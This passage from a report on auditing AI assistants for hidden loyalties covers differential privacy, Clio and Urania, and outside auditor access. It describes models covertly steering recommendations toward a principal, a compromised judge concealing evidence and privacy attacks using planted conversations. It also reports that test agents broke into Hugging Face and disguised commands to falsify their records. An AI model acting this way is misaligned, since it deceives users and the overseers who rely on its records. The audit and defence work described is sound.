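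| Conversations left | Expected wins for the principal without a loyalty | Average wins with the loyalty | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 (all purchasing) | 62,500 | 62,631 | 0.6 |
| 25,000 | 6,250 | 6,381 | 1.9 |
| 2,500 | 625 | 756 | 6.1 |
| 250 (exactly those that meet the condition) | 63 | 194 | 19 |

With 2,500 conversations left, the loyalty would be hard to miss, and every firm's count would be far above 50. In the last row, the three rivals would win about 19 times each, which is below the minimum size, so the auditor would see 194 wins for the principal's firm and three blanks. If the auditor also had the total of 250, they could work out that the rivals had shared 56 wins. Anthropic's appendix describes this kind of deduction and counts it as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

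The results depend heavily on how well Claude answers the two questions. Anthropic warns that if a facet requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation doesn't support it. Without a "no recommendation" option, Claude might name whichever firm the assistant mentioned first. Small changes in wording can also put conversations in the wrong category, and Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

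Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, where they could compare each answer with the text. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. WildChat probably also has few serious purchasing decisions. It would be safer to have authorized staff at the deployer label a few hundred purchasing conversations by hand and report only how often Claude agreed with their labels.

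An auditor who suspects Claude itself of a hidden loyalty would need an independent judge model to answer the facet questions about each conversation. The deployer could run this judge on its own servers. A compromised judge could record "no recommendation" for exactly the conversations that reveal the loyalty, and the auditor would have no transcripts to check.

A deployer might also object to publishing the firms' names. Anthropic's privacy rules count linking an identifiable organization to its private activities, such as developing an unannounced product, as a harm. A count of the assistant's recommendations mainly reveals the assistant's behavior, so it arguably falls outside this rule. If the rule does apply, the published table could replace the names with codes, as long as the auditor knew which code stood for the suspect.

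A multiple-choice facet is much less useful if the auditor has no suspect. Listing 2,000 possible principals would leave most counts below the minimum, and a free-text answer would lose the principal's name. The auditor could instead ask whether the assistant ranked a product first even though another met more of the user's stated requirements. This question doesn't require any names, but it would miss the many cases in which the principal's product was a defensible choice.

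### How well the summaries protect users

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy by having Claude rate the text at different stages of a run on 5,000 conversations (a list of runs in the same paper gives 25,000). Claude found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the cluster summaries that analysts see. Its ratings were correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

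Other kinds of summary are much less safe. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted unique strings, such as made-up email addresses, in many of 3,000 artificial conversations. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarized each by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta didn't test Clio, which asks Claude to paraphrase, so this result mainly shows the danger of quoting users.

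Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter that deleted email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. No planted strings got through, as expected, since the filter included patterns designed to match them. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 dropped clusters had contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. Losing small clusters to protect privacy is worrying for a loyalty audit, because they are likely to contain the rare patterns an auditor wants to find.

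Annamalai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an outsider adds conversations to the data to expose someone else's. They used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Each of their 100 targets was an artificial medical chat, which they mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to use the cluster summaries to learn a disease in the patient's medical history.

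The study's headline figure, up to 65%, comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models. The attacker gave an answer for 65 of the 100 patients, and all but one were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the attacker answered in only 17 cases but was right every time. When a stronger version of the attack had to name a disease for every patient, it was right in 39% of cases with Claude models, compared with 22% for guesses made without the summaries.

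The attack became less effective as the data grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of diseases recovered with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 2% among 100,000. But the few answers it still gave were all correct, so the attacker could rely on them. Annamalai and colleagues consider even a handful of such cases a serious breach.

The final privacy check gave almost no protection. Across the study's four model families, 163 cluster summaries revealed the disease to an attacker who knew five symptoms, and the check flagged none of them. More than half received the top privacy rating. The rating model's explanations often stated that age, gender and a medical condition were too general to identify anyone. Anthropic's own test found no private information, but it used the same rating scale, so these results weaken that finding. It may still hold for traffic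 that nobody has tampered with.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. The company questioned how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic calls such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations, because Anthropic publishes the sampling dates only after a study. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and get past both the automated check and human reviewers. Anthropic asked outside testers to examine the pilot's results, and they failed to identify any users.

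Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers never considered the people most likely to try. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know in advance how a study works and would have access to its results. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and cite claims that malicious actors already do this routinely. They don't expect better filters to be enough without formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the published result.

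Anthropic's argument from sampling is strong for a broad study. If an analyst drew 250,000 conversations from a month of the pump assistant's traffic, any given conversation would have a 1 in 1,200 chance of being in the sample. But a loyalty audit would lose much of this protection. To find enough steered officers, the auditor would screen for conversations about purchasing and might include all of them, in which case an attacker could be sure that the target's was in the sample. The second facet would then divide the data into small groups.

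An auditor could lower the risk by asking only for the count of recommended suppliers rather than written summaries. OpenAI uses fixed categories in a similar tool, and Annamalai and colleagues think such categories make it unlikely that an attacker could extract free text such as a medical history. A rare combination of categories could still single out one conversation, for instance if only one customer that week was buying a particular kind of pump.

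## Formal privacy guarantees and what they cost the search

Clio relies on language models to leave out personal details, and Annamalai and colleagues got around this by planting conversations containing instructions for those models. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to set a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one record. The limit holds whatever else is in the data, including anything an attacker has planted. But the noise that hides one patient's conversation also hides a single steered purchase, which makes an auditor's job harder.

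### The guarantee

Imagine two logs, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A program M analyzes a log and publishes a result that is partly random. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set of possible results E:

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

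Epsilon (ε) limits how much adding one conversation can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) allows a small chance that this limit fails. If δ is zero, the extra conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and at most 4% more likely when ε is 0.04. Delta has to be tiny, because a program that published one random conversation in full from a log of 10 million would satisfy the definition with ε at zero and δ at one in 10 million.

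A program can publish a count privately by adding Laplace noise, a random whole number x whose probability is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding one conversation to the log raises the true count by at most 1, and so changes the probability of each published number by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, however large the log is.

It also matters whether the guarantee covers one conversation or one user. Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, protects single conversations. If a purchasing officer has 20 conversations in the log and ε is 1, the limit for all of them together is e^20, or about 485 million, which is practically no limit. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an important open problem.

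### How Urania summarizes a log

Urania produces the same kind of output as Clio, a set of clusters with short descriptions, but adds noise wherever information from many conversations comes together:

1. As in Clio, a language model summarizes each conversation and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centers. It outputs only the centers, since a list of each cluster's members would reveal who was in the data. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest center internally.
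3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The last step uses no more of the privacy budget, because no later use of a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee. The model that writes the description receives no conversations, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat one.

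The keyword list can come from public data or from the log itself. If it comes from the log, Urania keeps a word only if its noisy count passes a threshold. For five keywords per conversation, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper gives a threshold of 66. A name that came up in fewer conversations would usually be dropped. The pump maker's name would pass, since thousands of honest conversations mention it. But a language model then cuts the list to about 200 words that have to cover every topic in the log, and the pump maker's name is unlikely to be among them.

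### The loss of quality

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because Anthropic hasn't published Clio's code, they wrote a simplified version for comparison and measured how many of its topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε in the table is the sum of the values for clustering and keywords, plus 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

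| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | none | none | none | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting is a fairly weak formal guarantee, since e^5 is about 148. Between the top and bottom private settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step down removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage, so the private clustering may drop some kinds of conversation first. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds, but losing the rare ones would do the most damage to a loyalty audit.

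The surviving summaries can also be vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-like system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model comparing the two systems' summaries still chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately.

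A small attack experiment is no more conclusive. The attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes this as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but with only 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The better argument for Urania is its proof, which holds however clever the attacker is.

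Google has since used Urania on real traffic with a much stricter limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini models to make or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04 and δ was zero, with one conversation as the protected unit. Random sampling helps keep ε this low because any given conversation may not be in the sample. The study still produced about 800 clusters after dropping those with fewer than 50 conversations.

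One part of that study resembles a loyalty audit. The researchers privately counted how often users' prompts named each of the 200 most-searched artists on Google. Rembrandt was named most often. An auditor could count recommended suppliers the same way, using the assistant's replies instead of the prompts.

### Analysis inside a sealed processor

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals, but someone still has to run the program on the raw conversations. Google's "provably private insights" system does this in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the area's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read the data or change the running program. It also produces a signed statement identifying the program, which outsiders can compare with published code.

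Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. The data come from users who have agreed to share them. The process has five steps:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and their privacy settings.
2. Before uploading, the phone checks that the service holding the keys runs in a sealed environment, and that its code and the policy appear in a public, tamper-resistant register.
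3. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows, which must also run in sealed environments.
4. Gemma 3, a small open language model, reads each transcript separately and assigns it a category, such as "reminder" or "business meeting".
5. Another program adds up the categories and releases the counts with noise.

Google can change the question it asks Gemma at any time without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee comes from the noise in step 5. Even a question designed to single out one person would produce only noisy counts.

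Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as "user-level", with an ε of 1. But according to the technical account, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee covers a whole user only if that user's phone uploads once in the period concerned.

These "provable" guarantees also have limits. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the system. Their system doesn't yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a program runs or how much encrypted data it sends. Tandon notes in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that there are known attacks on the secrecy of current hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that adds cryptographic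 protection to the hardware, so users need to trust any single party less.

In the pump example, a sealed environment would mainly protect users from the auditor, since the deployer can already read the log. It would also assure the auditor that the agreed judge produced the counts, but not that the log is complete. The auditor could also replay each conversation inside the environment with the firms' names swapped, and publish only how often the winner changed.

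That replay would require running the assistant itself in the sealed environment, which may not be practical yet. According to Tandon, Google's production system handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch with a 4-billion-parameter model, and models above 20 billion parameters are hard to run because of speed and memory. One batch could cover a day of purchasing conversations, but the full log would take about 100 batches. A 4-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to judge reliably whether a supplier ranking is slanted.

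### The limit on detection

Suppose the auditor has a test that looks only at the private output and raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time when there is no loyalty. Now take a log with k steered conversations and remove them one by one. If δ is zero, each removal can lower the probability of an alarm by at most a factor of e^ε. After k removals, no steering is left, so that probability is at most 1%. Working backwards gives the limit:

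probability of detection ≤ e^(kε) × false-alarm rate

With k = 2 and ε = 1, this limit is e² × 1%, or 7.4%. Two is realistic because a random sample of 250,000 conversations contains 1.75 steered ones on average. An auditor who could read both conversations might recognize each as steered, but no analysis of the private output can exceed 7.4%. The following limits all assume a false alarm rate of 1%.

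| Steered conversations in the data | Limit at ε = 0.04 | Limit at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 70 (one day) | 16% | none |
| 2,100 (30 days) | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%. At ε = 1, this happens with five or more steered conversations, and the pump assistant's log has far more than that in a full day. At ε = 0.04, it happens with 116 or more, which the assistant reaches on its second day. If the guarantee protects users instead of conversations, k is the number of users the assistant steered, so an officer who received slanted advice 10 times would count only once.

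A simple count comes very close to the limit. Suppose the judge is perfect and a model without a hidden loyalty would produce no steered conversations. The auditor adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the number of steered conversations, publishes the result, and raises an alarm if it is above 3.9. (For simplicity, the noise can take fractional values here.) Noise alone exceeds that threshold 1% of the time. With two steered conversations, the result exceeds it 7.4% of the time, and with 70 it almost always does.

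### Exploring the log or counting one thing

For a full day's log, the limit allows detection at ε = 1, but the auditor still has to publish something that shows the loyalty. Urania's clusters would mostly describe what officers ask about, as Clio's do, and the noise would make those descriptions vaguer.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to decide on the questions first. Its system, also called SHIP, works out which attributes the analyst's questions require, classifies every conversation by them, and publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. On public WildChat conversations at ε = 1, a language model using only SHIP's output answered 63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 6% for Urania's output. For questions that combined several attributes, the figures were 53% and 6%.

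Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for this kind of test. Their answer key sorted conversations into three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may have favored SHIP. They also note that the test doesn't measure how well a system reveals unexpected patterns, which is Urania's purpose. Still, the gap is so large that an auditor with a suspect should ask about that suspect directly.

Naming the suspects in advance also avoids losing rare names. When a system discovers categories from the data, it has to suppress those with low counts. If the auditor writes the list without looking at the log, the names on it reveal nothing about the log, so the system can publish a noisy count for every name. Google's sealed system supports both approaches.

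For a single count, the noise is small. With a standard deviation of 1.4 at ε = 1, 70 steered conversations stand out by a factor of about 50. The judge's mistakes are a much bigger problem. In one day of purchasing traffic, the judge correctly flags 56 conversations for the principal's firm and wrongly flags about 100 for each firm. Comparing the two firms takes two counts, so suppose each gets half of an ε of 1:

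- 14.1, the standard deviation from the judge's false flags
- 4.0, the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the difference
- √(14.1² + 4.0²) ≈ 14.7, both together
- 56 ÷ 14.7 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 4.0 without privacy noise

Halving the judge's false alarms would raise the result from 3.8 to 5.2, so a better judge would help the auditor far more than a looser privacy limit.

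At a total ε of 0.04, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 100, and the one-day result falls to about 0.5 standard deviations. This noise doesn't grow with the log, so over 30 days of purchasing traffic, the excess reaches 1,680 flags and the result is about 13 standard deviations. A strict limit therefore mainly means that the auditor needs records from a longer period, provided that the loyalty is steady. More months of records won't help if the loyalty acts only during the few days around a tender.

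### The privacy budget

Each new question about the same records reveals a little more. As Knop and Liu explain, two analyses that each satisfy the definition at ε together satisfy it only at 2ε. Privacy researchers therefore treat ε as a budget that each analysis partly uses up.

An auditor checking 25 candidate principals in 20 kinds of traffic could quickly use up a privacy budget. With 500 separate questions and a total ε of 1, each question gets 0.002, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 700. More efficient accounting, of the kind Chen and colleagues use, would reduce this to roughly 120 if δ is one in a million. Either level of noise would hide a day's 70 cases.

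The auditor can avoid most of this noise by asking one question with 500 possible answers. The judge assigns each conversation at most one label, such as "steers toward candidate 7 in a purchasing conversation". An extra conversation changes at most one count, by 1, so the noise in every count has a standard deviation of only 1.4. But when a reply helps two candidates, the judge has to choose between them.

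This doesn't help with follow-up questions, which auditors think of only after seeing the first results. Asking them about another day's records uses a separate privacy budget, because no conversation is in both sets. Exploring one day's records and testing the suspicion on another's therefore reduces the privacy loss for each conversation, as well as guarding against false positives. However, a customer who uses the assistant every day loses some protection with each new set.

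In Google's sealed system, the access policy fixes ε, δ and how many times an upload may contribute to a result. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, each upload may contribute only once. The key service records how much of the privacy budget has been used and stores the record with the decryption keys. An operator who tried to reset the budget by wiping the record would also destroy the keys and lose access to the data.

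Whoever writes the policy therefore decides how much an auditor can learn. In a log audit, that would probably be the deployer, which may have something to hide. It could set ε so low that the auditor would need years of records to detect a loyalty. It could also use up the whole privacy budget on its own product statistics before the audit. Either choice could pass for concern about users' privacy. Publishing the policy would let outsiders see its terms but not change them. The auditor would be in a stronger position if the policy reserved part of the budget for audits before the deployer began collecting records.

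## What outside auditors are allowed to see

Most of the methods described so far need records that only the deployer holds. An outside auditor gets them if the deployer agrees to share them or a law compels it to. Outsiders have usually received much less than the full log.

### Forms of access

The table orders the forms of access roughly by how much they reveal.

| Form of access | What the auditor sees | Loyalties it could expose | Main risk to users |
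|---|---|---|---|
| Published aggregates | Totals and summaries the company chose to publish | Broad favoritism that someone thought to count | Low, unless a group is very small |
| Questions the company runs for outsiders | Totals that answer the auditor's own questions | A loyalty to a principal the auditor already suspects | Moderate, since narrow questions create small groups |
| De-identified samples | Conversations without names | Fairly common loyalties, even with an unknown principal | High, because other details can identify people |
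| Records after an incident | Full transcripts of one event | A loyalty that has already done visible harm | Depends on whether users took part |
| Evaluators inside the company | Models, training data and staff | Loyalties that leave traces in training or in the company's own use | Low while customer data stay off limits |
| A regulator's compulsory powers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Potentially any, including one the company's leaders planted | High if the regulator collects raw conversations |

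The order is rough because wide access to a company doesn't always include its logs. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices may see unreleased models but no customer conversations.

Anyone can read published aggregate statistics, but these seldom cover favoritism. For the pump assistant, they might show that 1% of conversations concern purchasing, but not which firms the assistant recommended.

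### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Outsiders learn more when they can write their own questions. In spring 2026, three research groups did this with Claude usage data, using the tool formerly called Clio. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

Two of the groups were university labs, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. The third was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them for expertise it lacked, but it also already knew and trusted all three. Each study went through six steps:

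1. The group wrote its research questions and the facets that Claude would fill in for each conversation. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped with the technical wording and assessed legal risks.
2. Anthropic ran the facets on the public WildChat conversations, and the group had a last chance to revise them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool.
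5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and altered or removed some before sending the group its data.
6. The group had about 60 days to analyze the data and write up its first results, which Anthropic checked for accuracy.

No outside researcher saw any conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. The Oxford group's early results linked Claude's warmth to users being more positive, and METR's suggested that newer models save programmers more time. None of the groups looked for favoritism, but Stanford's result suggests that even consumer chats contain many decisions a hidden loyalty could influence.

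The agreements let Anthropic review users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. But the Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data they received. According to Anthropic, it altered or removed 1.9% of the reviewed clusters for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, and gave reasons each time. It also withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

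These shares are small, and the reasons seem sensible. But the pump assistant steers only 0.0007% of its conversations, so removing even one cluster could remove every steered conversation in a sample. Anthropic cut descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and a cluster about a code word that changes the model's behavior could easily be mistaken for one.

Accuracy is a bigger problem for a loyalty audit. Anthropic cautions that the tool's published tests covered facets about a conversation's topic, and that nobody has validated the facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behavior. It also warns that Claude tends to assume the worst, for instance by labeling a correct, unhedged answer "overconfidence". Clusters of "biased recommendations" would therefore be weak evidence of a loyalty.

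The process also makes follow-up questions slow. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but outsiders couldn't do this on Claude data because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review. An auditor who noticed that one pump maker won unusually often would next want to ask about order sizes, then about particular model versions.

For the privacy audit, Anthropic gave testers at Imperial College London the cluster descriptions, its list of privacy risks, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since it revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organization. Annamalai and colleagues dispute that the audit rules out their attack, which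 uses planted conversations.

Like Anthropic's own published studies, the pilot covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals and left out Team, Enterprise and API traffic. The Claude Code sample was further limited to individuals who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

### Conversations without names

An auditor who can read the conversations can notice a slant nobody thought to look for, and can rerun the text with company names swapped. WildChat provides this access for volunteers' chats. Courts can also order it, as one did when it made OpenAI hand over de-identified ChatGPT logs in a copyright case.

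Removing names doesn't reliably hide who wrote a text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's views on AI, without the participants' names. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, looked through the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned specific studies. Northeastern's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* reports that she used a widely available language model to link a quarter of these to a particular paper, and in some cases to a particular scientist. She had her first results within a day of the release.

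Six interviews out of 125 is about 5%, and scientists who describe their published work are unusually easy to identify. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and that it had attributed no answers to anyone. But people who use a chatbot at work haven't agreed to publication and may give just as many clues to their identity. An officer's request might state the pump's flow rate, the delivery date and the kind of plant. Anyone who found the matching public tender would know the buyer.

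Deleting more details would protect the officer better, but removing every name would also hide the principal, as it does in Clio's summaries. If each name were replaced with its own code throughout the sample, an auditor could count how often each party wins, but would need help from someone with the key to the codes to check whether the winner deserved it.

### Records of the Hugging Face incident

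After a serious incident, a company may show outsiders complete transcripts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigate at its offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

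The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but the investigators found that roughly 1,200 had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13 and excluded both earlier incidents in training and its own investigation. It first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, once to explain how it had put the datasets together and once to supply a more complete set of transcripts, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

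OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged making some judgment calls with the aim of keeping developers willing to invite outsiders in future.

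The investigators had full transcripts, but there was so much text that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were also not fully accurate. The agents in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. All the cases METR saw were small, but they show that a model can falsify parts of its own record. A secretly loyal purchasing agent that could do this might hide a search it had rigged in its principal's favor.

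The transcripts came from test agents, so the inquiry posed little risk to users and sets only a limited precedent for auditing customers' conversations. It also began because a break-in had already come to light, whereas a model recommending the wrong pump would probably never count as an incident.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need, among other things, the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. Classifiers would be particularly useful for detecting loyalties because they could look for training examples that reward recommending one firm. A reader commenting on the online post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access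 that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

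Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public.

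The outsiders with the widest access to Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, so they can't read the records that a log audit needs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because US bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, including its customers' accounts.

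Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it.

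Auditors may be allowed to see evidence that they cannot publish. For a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers saw sensitive internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

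OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources open to them include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI.
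- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from scores for its attempts.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of the project as six weeks.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

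Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), saying that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

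These restrictions matter for secret loyalties because the evidence of intent may be in a message between colleagues. If a senior leader had planted the loyalty, that person might also influence whom the assessors could interview. Even so, access to training data and unfinished models lets assessors run checks that logs can't replace, such as comparing a model before and after the stage of training that made it favor one firm.

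Embedded evaluators could also examine how the company uses its own models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise from this internal use, often long before release, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers it. Records of internal use contain few secrets belonging to outside customers. A model's loyalty to a company leader would also be likely to show there, for example in how it reviews a rival executive's proposals.

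### Legal duties and powers

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. Such systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can ask providers for these logs.

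These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The rules probably wouldn't cover the pump assistant at all, because advice on buying industrial equipment is not on the list. Even for a covered system, a record of events that omits the full text of its replies might satisfy the Act.

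Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and other information from a model's provider. It can also evaluate the model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

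The articles that set out these powers don't mention users' conversations. The Commission would have to argue that it needs the conversations to assess the provider's compliance with the Act, and a provider could object that a slanted supplier ranking breaches none of its duties. The power to test the model is clearer, but a test without real conversations has all the weaknesses of testing before release.

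US authorities can also compel companies to produce records in an investigation or a lawsuit. Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over incidents in which it allegedly lost control of its models. Neither case concerns hidden loyalties, but authorities could use the same legal tools to investigate one.

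Legal powers to demand evidence are most valuable when the company's own leaders are suspects, since they are unlikely to volunteer it. But the government may itself be the party the model is secretly loyal to, or may want to know what its critics ask a chatbot. Letting officials demand totals from the logs, or send an independent expert to the deployer, would be less dangerous than letting them collect raw conversations.

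### Traffic that no outsider sees

Some conversations would stay out of reach even if a deployer opened its whole log. They include several kinds of use that would interest an attacker:

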